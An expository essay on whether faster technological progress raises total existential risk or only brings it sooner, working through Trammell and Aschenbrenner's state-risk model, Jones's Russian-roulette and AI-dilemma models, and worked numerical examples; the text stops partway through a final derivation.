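# Whether faster technological discovery raises total catastrophic risk or only brings it sooner

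## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and economists debate whether faster technological progress raises the chance that an existential catastrophe ever occurs, lowers it, or only changes the timing. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some ruin as complete and permanent. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of an invention that adds to this risk, and engineered pathogens may become another. Other inventions reduce it, as vaccines do for plagues, and the wealth that technology brings can pay for further protection. Faster discovery brings both the dangers and the protections earlier.

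Much of the worry starts from the view that faster discovery adds danger. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that human power has grown far faster than human wisdom, and he expects the risk to rise with each further century of technological progress unless people seriously try to protect themselves. In an interview with Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, he said new dangers will come at an ever greater pace because they stem from that growing power. Ord does not conclude that technology is bad, since without it asteroids or other natural disasters would eventually end humanity. Still, the obvious conclusion is to slow down, and people have been drawing it for decades. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) trace it back to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth and find it again in recent calls to pause AI development.

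Another view is that the speed of discovery does not affect total risk. The economist Charles Jones has modelled risky innovation as Russian roulette, in which each new technology is a pull of the trigger. If humanity will pull the trigger the same number of times at any speed, going faster brings any catastrophe sooner without changing its probability. On this view, slowing down would only delay a catastrophe, and changing the odds would require stopping.

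Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further, arguing that speeding up all technologies will usually lower total catastrophic risk, because the world then spends less time in each dangerous condition and richer societies will pay more for safety. In conference slides for the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add the condition that society must regulate the technology optimally, though the regulator need not care much about the far future.

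Everyone here can grant that faster discovery might make next year more dangerous. The disagreement is about the total over all years.

### From a yearly danger to a total

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. Ord defines the term slightly more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes an inescapable dystopia. Permanence matters for the arithmetic of risk because it means the catastrophe can happen only once.

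The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk, written X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. With $\delta_t$ for the hazard rate at time t,

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt, \qquad P(\text{no catastrophe, ever}) = e^{-X}.$$

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 100 years and zero afterwards. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% for the present day, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern.) Then X is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, and the chance of suffering it is 9.5%. Adding the yearly rates would give 10%, which is too high because it counts risk from years after the catastrophe has already happened. The gap widens as X grows. An X of 1 means a 63% chance of catastrophe, and X can go well above 1 because it is a sum of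 rates, not a probability.

A probability for a whole century can also be converted into an annual hazard rate, which helps in interpreting other people's estimates. Ord's best guess for the present century is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, which is a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. His guess for the twentieth century, one in a hundred, comes to about 0.01% a year. He offers both as personal judgements open to revision. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the hazard from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. If Ord is even roughly right, humans create almost all of the danger, so the pace of invention could plausibly affect it.

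Over all future time, X can be infinite even if the hazard rate is small. A world with a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand, and no chance of lasting forever. X is also infinite if the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, because each doubling of the elapsed time adds as much risk as the doubling before. But if the rate starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 2% each year, X is 0.05 and the chance of catastrophe is 4.9%. A long future therefore requires a hazard rate that falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

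### State risk and transition risk

The hazard rate does not show what produces the danger. The distinction that matters most here is between state risk and step risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Ord also discusses it in *The Precipice*.

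A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as a society stays in a given condition, such as possessing nuclear weapons. Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis shows how it works. On 27 October 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, out of radio contact and under depth charges, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused his consent. Nobody invented anything that day. The danger came from one more day of living with weapons that already existed, and a world that keeps them for another century faces another century of such days. (Ord puts the chance that the crisis would escalate to a nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent. Whether such a war would have ended humanity is a separate matter, and he thinks it far from certain.)

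A transition risk is a danger that a society faces once, when it develops or introduces a technology. Bostrom calls this a step risk. The usual example is building an AI system much more capable than people, with immediate effects that nobody can foresee. If the danger comes from switching the system on, spending twelve years building it instead of ten does not by itself add two years' worth of danger. The extra years might even reduce the danger if engineers use them to make the system safer.

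A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, whereas a transition risk, according to the EA Forum entry, creates no presumption for or against speed. The answer then depends on the details of the technology. For example, the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* report that Bostrom considers fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he thinks the dangers of waiting in a world without advanced AI are small compared with the danger of its arrival. Someone who thought waiting was the greater danger would have a reason to want the hardware sooner.

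Technologies often carry both transition risk and state risk. An engineered virus could escape from the laboratory that first makes it, which is a transition risk. Once the method is widely known, the world faces a state risk until it has a defence.

### The time of perils and the urn

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined planetary civilisations that discover science, gain the power to destroy themselves almost at once, and then limit that power or perish. He called the interval the time of perils. In the terms above, it is a limited period of high hazard rate followed by lasting safety. Derek Parfit had expressed similar ideas in the 1980s, and Bostrom (2002) warned in *Existential Risks* that accelerating progress might be bringing humanity to a "critical phase". Ord calls the period the Precipice, dates it from the first atomic explosion, and expects it to last a few centuries at most. Lasting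 safety is the most important part of the definition, because without it X is infinite and the danger continues beyond today's high hazard rate.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, and that drawing it would almost certainly bring devastation unless the world had first acquired far stronger policing and global governance. (For most of his argument, "devastation" means something milder than existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would count.) The time between draws can matter a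 good deal in Bostrom's account, because a vulnerability opened by one invention may close when a later one offers protection. The urn image by itself leaves this out and suggests that only the contents matter, not the speed of drawing, which is the intuition behind Jones's roulette.

### What "faster" can mean

We can simplify by treating technology as a single level that rises by 2% a year. There are several ways to speed up that rise, and they have different consequences.

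A brief burst of discovery raises the level of technology above its old path until a slump brings it back. Ten years later, technology is at the level it would have reached without the burst.

In a lasting jump, the level rises at once and then keeps growing at the old rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a 22% jump, which at 2% growth puts the world permanently ten years ahead. A temporary rise in the growth rate can produce the same lead gradually, as when a decade at 4% is followed by a return to 2%. This differs from the brief burst, which is also "temporary", because the lead remains after the extra growth ends.

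If the growth rate rises permanently, the lead keeps widening. If it stays at 4%, the world reaches in 50 years the level it would otherwise have reached in 100.

The same terms describe slowing down. A pause that researchers later make up for is a burst in reverse, one they never make up for is a lasting delay, and a permanent halt is stagnation.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates how large a speed-up might be. Its section on "a century in a decade" describes the discoveries of 1925 to 2025, including penicillin and the atomic bomb, compressed into ten years. If progress then returned to its old pace, this would be a temporary acceleration with a lasting lead of ninety years.

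It matters a great deal whether dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Uniform acceleration brings every risk-relevant technology forward in the same order and with the same relative spacing, while selective acceleration brings some forward more than others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that supporting vaccine research and discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace. Their argument for speed applies in its simple form only to a perfectly balanced acceleration, which speeds up everything that affects the hazard rate, including laws and safety policies. Few speed-ups in practice are this balanced; for example, a tool that halves the time needed to design a protein does not shorten the time a parliament needs to pass a law.

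### The possible verdicts

A speed-up can lower X, leave it unchanged or raise it. A fourth possibility is that catastrophe is certain at any speed. Four hypothetical worlds show how each of these outcomes can arise when the pace of invention permanently doubles. The percentages are the chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

| Invented world | Normal pace | Double pace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
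| Hazard of 0.1% a year until an invention, due in year 100, ends the danger | X = 0.1 (9.5%) | X = 0.05 (4.9%) | Total risk falls |
| Ten risky inventions, each adding 0.01 to X whenever it comes | X = 0.1 (9.5%) | X = 0.1 (9.5%) | Only the date moves |
| A weapon arrives in year 50 and brings a hazard of 0.2% a year, until a treaty that takes effect in year 100 at either pace | X = 0.1 (9.5%) | X = 0.15 (13.9%) | Total risk rises |
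| Hazard of 0.1% a year for ever, whatever anyone invents | X infinite (100%) | X infinite (100%) | Catastrophe is certain |

The first three worlds are equally dangerous at the normal pace, so today's level of risk does not show whether a speed-up will raise or lower it. That depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it, and on whether the danger ever passes. If it can pass, will richer societies spend enough on safety to end it? Which protections, like the treaty in the table, stay on a fixed schedule when invention speeds up? And if only some technologies speed up, does the weapon or the defence gain more?

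People can agree on the value of X and still disagree about whether to welcome faster discovery. Even if a speed-up only moves the date of a catastrophe, the people alive at the time lose years they would have had, while an earlier cure reaches patients who would have died waiting for it.

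## When the danger lies in having a technology

The simplest way to model state risk is to let the hazard rate depend on a society's level of technology and on nothing else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin there. They write A for the level of technology and $\delta(A)$ for the hazard rate at that level, so at time t

$$\delta_t = \delta(A_t).$$

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society at a given level of technology faces the same yearly danger whether it reached that level in 2026 or 2226. They also assume that the hazard rate is above zero at every level, and that technology keeps rising and eventually passes every level. They leave out any danger that comes from the act of inventing, and at this stage they also leave out decisions about how much to spend on safety.

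A level of technology here means a whole state of the world, which might include a widespread ability to engineer pathogens along with the ability to spot a new disease, make a vaccine for it or run a quarantine. The hazard rate rises if the next decade's inventions help attackers more than defenders, and falls if they help defenders more. It could rise and fall many times as A grows.

### From years to levels

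Cumulative risk X is a sum over time. To see what speed does to it, it helps to do the same sum over levels of technology instead. Let $\dot{A}$ be the speed of progress, the amount by which A rises per year. In a short time dt, technology rises by $dA = \dot{A}\,dt$, so crossing a small stretch dA takes $dt = dA/\dot{A}$ years. Substituting this into the definition of X gives

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \delta(A)\,\frac{1}{\dot{A}}\,dA,$$

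where $A_0$ is today's level and $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which society is moving when it reaches level A.

The term $1/\dot{A}$ is the number of years society takes to advance one unit of technology, so each level adds to X its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there. Society crosses every level exactly once at any speed, and speed does not change the hazard rate at any level. Since $\dot{A}$ appears only in the denominator, moving faster through any stretch of levels shrinks that stretch's contribution to X.

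Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage that has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and lasts 60 years at the normal pace of progress. The stage adds 60 × 0.005 = 0.30 to X, and the chance of getting through it is $e^{-0.30}$, or 74%. If progress is twice as fast, the society faces the same weapons and pathogens for only 30 years. The stage then adds 0.15 to X, and the chance of getting through it rises to 86%.

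Halving the hazard rate would do as much good as halving the time, since 60 years at 0.25% also gives 0.15. Speed does shorten exposure, but survival depends on exposure multiplied by danger, and a society can reduce either. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper for business readers, misses this when it calls speed "the only instrument that compresses exposure" and concludes that caution should never mean slowing down.

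The benefit of faster progress also depends on when the speedup happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that multiplying the speed of progress by m for a short time lowers X by $\delta(m-1)$ for each year the speedup lasts. Doubling the speed for a year in the middle of the dangerous stage therefore lowers X by 0.005. Doing so when the hazard rate is 0.01% lowers it by 0.0001, one-fiftieth as much.

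### Jumps, bursts and pauses

In this invented society, 20 quieter years with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year come before the dangerous stage. After that stage, the hazard rate falls so quickly that the rest of the future adds almost no risk. The table shows how various changes of pace affect the society.

| Change of pace | Years at 0.1% | Years at 0.5% | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
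| None | 20 | 60 | 0.32 | 72.6% |
| Technology jumps 20 years ahead today and keeps its lead | 0 | 60 | 0.30 | 74.1% |
| The same jump, but a slump cancels it after 5 years | 15 | 65 | 0.34 | 71.2% |
| Progress is twice as fast from today on | 10 | 30 | 0.16 | 85.2% |
| Progress pauses for 5 years just before the dangerous stage, and researchers never catch up | 25 | 60 | 0.325 | 72.3% |
| The same pause, but researchers catch up at once when it ends | 25 | 55 | 0.30 | 74.1% |
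| Progress stops for good today | No end | 0 | Infinite | 0% |

The lasting jump immediately raises the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, but it improves the chance of survival, because the society skips 20 years of risk and the dangerous stage lasts no longer than it would have anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as cutting a slice out of the curve of the hazard rate over time. Everything after the cut moves closer to the present, and the total hazard falls by the area of the slice. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes the same kind of jump, a short burst that leaves every form of progress permanently a year ahead.

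In the real world, a jump in technology might avoid only a little risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a ten-year jump made today, assuming a hazard rate of 0.1% a year that would otherwise grow by 2% a year. The jump immediately raises the hazard rate by about 22% but lowers X, the cumulative hazard, by 0.011. In their simulation, which also includes safety policy, this raises the chance of survival, about 65% without the jump, by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

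If a slump cancels the jump, the argument fails, because society no longer crosses each level only once. The society in the table enters the dangerous stage, falls back out of it and later has to go through all of it again. In general, a temporary change in the level of technology changes X by the difference between the two hazard rates, added up over the time the change lasts. Here that is an extra 0.4% a year for five years, or 0.02. A temporary burst can also lower X, if it carries society from a dangerous level to a safer one.

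A five-year pause that researchers never make up for adds five years at 0.1% without shortening the dangerous stage. But if they catch up as soon as it ends, the society spends five more years before the dangerous stage and five fewer in it, and X falls by as much as it does with the lasting jump. So even in a model where faster progress lowers risk, a pause can reduce total risk if it comes before a dangerous stage and a rapid recovery follows. The reduction comes from the recovery, when the society moves quickly through the dangerous levels. Someone who proposes a pause for this reason needs to explain why researchers would catch up afterwards.

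### When today's danger misleads

In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the phrase "illusion of risky growth" for the mistake of seeing the hazard rate rise and concluding that total risk has risen too. People living through the jump in the table would find this mistake hard to avoid, because they would see new weapons and more frequent close calls. For a long time, they would also be right that the jump had made catastrophe more likely so far. After 20 years, the society that jumped has an accumulated risk of 0.10, against 0.02 without the jump. The two are equal after 76 years, and only then does the society that jumped begin to have the lower accumulated risk.

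The slides acknowledge that people who care mainly about their own lifetimes could therefore reasonably prefer slower progress. This reverses the usual argument, which is to slow down for the sake of the distant future.

Historical trends can mislead in the same way. Ord's guesses imply that the hazard rate is now about 18 times its twentieth-century average. If he is right, technology has made the world more dangerous per year, but slower progress in the twentieth century would not necessarily have made humanity safer overall. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, slower progress would have delayed today's dangers without reducing them, and humanity would have spent some extra years in a nuclear standoff first.

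The opposite mistake is to infer from a falling hazard rate after a slump or a pause that total risk has fallen. The society may only have gone back to a safer level of technology that it will have to leave again.

### Stopping for good

In this model, if technology stops advancing for good, the hazard rate stays constant, and any constant rate above zero makes an eventual catastrophe certain. This is true even for a society that would probably have survived if it had kept advancing. Stagnation would be perfectly safe if nothing already invented could end civilisation. In the abstract of the paper's December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their result with a growing literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe.

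Going back to older technology does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might well be much lower than today, since nobody had nuclear weapons then. But people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnological hazards of the following century again. They argue that if such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

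If each replay of the twentieth century carries a 1% risk, which is Ord's guess for the century itself, the chance of getting through all of them drops below one half after 69. A single reset lowers the chance of survival by only about one percentage point, so in the model, humanity is doomed because the resets repeat endlessly. This result also requires the replays to be equally dangerous. If the world went back to 1924 but people remembered the Cuban Missile Crisis, they might handle a second one better. The model rules this out because it counts what people have learned about avoiding war as part of the level of technology, which the shock takes away.

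Aschenbrenner argues against stopping more bluntly, writing that the risk comes from stagnation and that growth leads to safety. A reader in the discussion thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asked what happens if the danger is still low today but will later rise to a high peak, and thought the argument would probably fail if that peak were high enough.

The reader is right in one respect. If the dangerous stage in the table has a hazard rate of 5% a year instead of 0.5%, X is 3.02 at the normal pace, and only about 5% of such societies survive. Doubling the pace raises this to 22%, so going faster is still much better. But a society that stops today, at 0.1% a year, takes about 3,000 years to accumulate as much risk as one that carries on at the normal pace. It is certain to end eventually, but someone who cares about the next thousand years has good reason to prefer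 stopping. With a high peak, the argument about pace therefore still holds, but the argument against stopping depends on how far ahead one looks.

### If catastrophe is certain at the normal pace

A temporary acceleration can remove only a finite amount of risk, so if X is infinite to begin with, it remains infinite and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever stays at zero.

A permanent acceleration can do more. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% and is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A, so that doubling A halves the hazard rate. If A rises by the same amount each year, each halving of the hazard rate takes twice as long as the one before. In the long run the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, so X is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

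If technology instead compounds at 2% a year, the hazard rate shrinks by about 2% a year and X is 0.05. The chance of survival rises from zero to 95%, although both societies pass through the same levels of technology with the same dangers.

Doubling the speed of progress would not have saved the first of these societies, because half of an infinite total risk is still infinite. To have a chance of surviving, it would have needed its progress to keep accelerating.

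### What the argument needs

In this model, a faster pace either lowers the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. This is true almost by definition if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Bostrom had already made the point informally in *Superintelligence*. They add a clear account of the conditions under which it holds.

The hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero, and quickly enough to keep X finite. The model gives no reason to expect this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has so far raised the danger, speeding it up to reduce existential risk means acting on "the blind hope" that the trend will reverse. In practice the requirement may be a little looser. The EA Forum post *what is existential security*, about Ord's term for a lasting condition of low risk, accepts a yearly risk that either keeps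 falling or stays extremely low and roughly stable. With a steady risk of one in a million a year, catastrophe would still happen eventually, but after a million years on average.

Doubt about whether the danger will pass weakens the case for speed without reversing it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that humanity is in the society from the table or in a world where catastrophe is certain at any pace. Their estimate of the chance of survival is 36% at the normal pace and 43% at double pace. The hopeless world contributes nothing to either figure, so only the hopeful one affects the choice. (This counts only whether catastrophe ever happens. In the hopeless world, speed could still change the date.)

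The result also requires the acceleration to be uniform, and doubt about this can reverse the conclusion. The change of variables works because everything that affects the hazard rate moves forward with A. If some protection instead arrives on a fixed date, as the treaty did in the earlier table of invented worlds, the hazard rate depends on the date as well as on A, and the result no longer holds.

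In recent models of AI development, slowing a company down has two opposing effects on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats state risk as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, so slowing an AI company down adds months of danger at each level of capability. But in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a slower company also has more time to build up safety knowledge before it reaches each level. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous the levels are and how productive the safety research is.

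All of this applies only to state risk. The EA Forum entry suggests that most existential risk is step risk, because natural risks tend to be state risks and human activity creates most of the danger. The inference is loose, since nuclear weapons are a human invention and pose a state risk. But the entry considers AI perhaps the clearest step risk, and if that is right, much of the danger may not depend on how long society stays at any level.

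## When the danger lies in inventing it

If most existential risk comes from introducing new technologies, as the EA Forum entry suggests, faster progress loses its main advantage. A society that progresses faster spends fewer years in a dangerous stage, but it still has to make every invention along the way.

Jones's Russian roulette, which comes from his article *Life and Growth* (2016), is the simplest model of this situation. In a draft of the article, Jones (2013) describes a series of generations, each of which inherits some knowledge and makes a single decision, whether to do research. Research usually produces an idea that makes everyone richer by a fixed percentage. With a small probability, it produces a disaster that kills the whole generation. A generation that does no research consumes what it inherited and runs no risk. (In his version another generation follows a disaster.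 Trammell and Aschenbrenner adapt the idea to a catastrophe that is permanent.)

Suppose humanity has ten risky inventions ahead of it, each with a 3% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten is $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, whether they arrive over a decade or a thousand years.

The chance of survival depends heavily on the number of inventions. If inventions never run out and never become safer, that chance drops below one half after 23 of them and eventually approaches zero, again regardless of the speed of discovery.

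Speed makes no difference here only under an assumption that is easy to doubt, which is that each invention is equally dangerous whether scientists develop it by itself or alongside nine others, and whether they prepare for a year or a century. If haste raises the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 4% per invention, the chance of surviving all ten falls from 74% to 66%.

### How much haste matters

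Trammell and Aschenbrenner use one formula to cover these cases. Without safety policy, their hazard rate is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha}\, \dot{A}_t^{\zeta}.$$

As before, A is the level of technology and $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises. The constant $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale of the danger, and α determines whether more advanced technologies are more dangerous than simpler ones. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed, so doubling the speed of invention multiplies the hazard rate by $2^\zeta$. If ζ is zero, speed has no effect on the hazard rate, and the formula describes pure state risk.

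Adding up the hazard over levels of technology, as in the previous section, gives

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\hat{A}} \bar\delta\, A^{\alpha}\, \dot{A}^{\zeta-1}\, dA,$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the level at which technology finally stops rising, if it ever does. The exponent falls from ζ to ζ − 1 because a faster society spends fewer years on each stretch. If ζ is 1, the extra danger per year exactly cancels the time saved, and speed has no effect on the total. Above 1, haste raises the total. Below 1, it lowers it.

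The table applies this to the ten inventions, supposing that society makes them twice as fast.

| ζ | Yearly danger multiplied by | Danger per invention multiplied by | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 81% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 65% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 54% |

If doubling the pace raises the chance of catastrophe per invention from 3% to 4%, ζ is about 1.4. In Jones's roulette, ζ is 1.

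A high ζ would not by itself explain why the world has become more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, invention can explain a rising hazard rate only if each new advance is more dangerous than the last.

### What could make haste more or less dangerous

Faster discovery can leave people less time to learn from one invention before they make the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which happens as people scale a technology up, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. Some side effects take years to appear, however widely people use the technology. In an early draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) notes that people once added radium to drinks, baths and makeup, and that thalidomide, lead paint and asbestos seemed safe at first. None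 of these threatened humanity. But if the effects of a dangerous technology took as long to appear, a society in a hurry might have built several successors by then.

It also matters how a society speeds up. In the same draft, Jones compares research to driving, which people can do slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. Researchers can set a strict safety threshold and introduce few ideas, or ignore safety and introduce many. If they speed up by loosening the threshold, the additional inventions are the ones a stricter threshold would have kept out, so the average invention becomes more dangerous. Hiring more researchers and keeping the threshold where it is would not have this effect. The same increase in speed could therefore go with different values of ζ. (Jones's equation is simpler than his analogy. It makes the death rate proportional to growth.)

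In Gan's model of an AI company, the danger of moving to a more capable system depends on how much capability rises, not how quickly. Haste is still dangerous indirectly, because it leaves the company less time for the safety research that would make later advances safer.

Some safeguards work in the other direction, because one safeguard can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every relevant biological experiment under way. Suppose a society can halve the danger from all of a year's experiments by giving up half of that year's consumption. If it runs two experiments in the same year instead of in successive years, it has to make that sacrifice only once. There is no such saving on safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

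Strictly speaking, shared safeguards do not change ζ. They change how much protection a society will choose to buy when invention speeds up. If a regulator is already limiting risk and balances safety against consumption optimally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma - 1}.$$

β measures how strongly the hazard rate falls when society gives up consumption for safety, and γ (gamma), which must be above 1 in this formula, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With the main simulation's values, a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, the threshold is 5. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace without any safety policy doubles the danger of each invention, while briefly doubling it with this regulator cuts that danger by about a third.

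That large reversal depends on the regulator tightening the rules as soon as invention speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared safeguards, and they expect that in other plausible models policy would not make faster invention safer.

They work out what follows from different values of ζ without estimating it. An estimate would be hard to get because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Researchers would have to study smaller accidents, perhaps by checking whether laboratories that expand quickly have more accidents per experiment. Even a reliable answer might not apply to the worst accidents or to a different technology. For AI, Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard rate, and without that measurement it is hard to tell how much danger haste adds.

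### Slowing down and stopping

In the roulette model, stopping after five of the ten inventions raises the chance of survival from 74% to 86%, while halving the pace leaves it at 74%. For a while, though, the two policies look equally successful. When a society at the normal pace has made all ten inventions, one at half the pace has made five, so its chance of having survived so far is also 86%, but it still faces the risk from the other five.

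If ζ is below 1, slowing down is worse than useless, yet stopping still works. With a ζ of 0.5, a society that cuts its pace to a quarter doubles the danger of every invention it goes on to make, whereas one that halts completely faces no further danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a complete halt is always the safest path in this formula if ζ is above zero, even where faster growth is safer than slower growth. A society that halts never reaches the later inventions, and one that merely slows down eventually reaches them all. (This assumes that existing technologies are harmless. State risk would make a permanent halt fatal in the end.)

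If ζ is above 1, slowing down reduces the danger. With a ζ of 2, halving the pace halves the danger of each invention and raises the chance of surviving all ten to 86%. That is as safe as stopping after five, but the society eventually gets all ten.

Slowing down can also give society time to stop if the evidence turns out badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that wants to scale up a technology more than the rest of society does. The scaling can't be undone, and nobody knows at the start whether the technology is good or bad. They show that a regulator who does not know how the firm learns gets the best worst-case guarantee from a speed limit. This caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in.

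In the roulette example, suppose that slower progress gives people time to recognise three of the ten inventions as too dangerous and leave them unmade. If the other seven still carry a 3% risk each, the chance of survival rises from 74% to 81%. This requires someone with the power to stop an invention from being made, because otherwise slower progress only delays it.

Jones asks when a society should stop doing research. In his 2013 draft, research is worthwhile only if the gain in consumption outweighs the chance of disaster multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. As people get richer, another 1% of consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and they have more to lose by dying. If γ is 1 or more, even a small risk eventually stops being worth taking, and research ends. If γ is below 1, each generation continues research as long as the gains are large enough relative to the risk, and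 a permanent catastrophe is then certain eventually. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out research that makes the world safer. When he adds life-saving inventions, concern for safety can slow the growth of consumption, for example from 4% to 1% a year, but never ends it.

### Jones's AI dilemma

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper later published as the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In the working paper's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures. Society chooses how many years to use the AI and, if it survives, keeps the higher consumption permanently.

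To compare the gain with the danger, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% risk of losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The AI offers a 10% gain, so society should use it. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should not use the AI at all.

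How soon society should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and consumption must grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and consumption needs to grow by only 57%.

In Jones's second model, society faces the danger once instead of every year. It either rejects the AI and continues to grow at 2% a year, or adopts it and faces one immediate chance of extinction. The last three columns of the table show the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for different rewards.

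| γ | First model: years of use | First model: total extinction risk accepted | Gamble for 10% growth | Gamble for infinite consumption at once | Gamble for 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for the gambles) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble, because people who are well off are already near the limit on wellbeing. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

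Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption as the reward, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

These percentages are risks that a society might accept, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. They also rest on the assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree and might accept less risk.

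The first model also shows why speed does not affect total risk in roulette. Suppose a faster AI brought 20% growth and a 2% risk each year. Society would stop at the same level of consumption in half the time, having taken the same total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore class Jones's model as one with a ζ of 1. The model cannot be used to decide whether developers should slow down, because that depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower, but leaves this out of his calculations. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a summary and extension for non-economists, adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing for some time is best under some of the assumptions he tried.

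### When both dangers are present

A society that already has nuclear weapons faces state risk from them and transition risk from inventing new technologies. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM quotes, they add that if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and there may be a limit to how fast a society should grow. But they still put the safest growth rate above zero as long as there is any state risk.

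A variation on the ten inventions shows where such a limit comes from. At the normal pace, society makes one invention every ten years, and each adds 0.03 to X. Let ζ be 2, so that doubling the pace doubles the danger of each invention. Until the tenth invention, which ends all further danger, society also faces a constant state risk of s a year. If it works at v times the normal pace, the risk per invention is

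$$\frac{10s}{v} + 0.03\,v.$$

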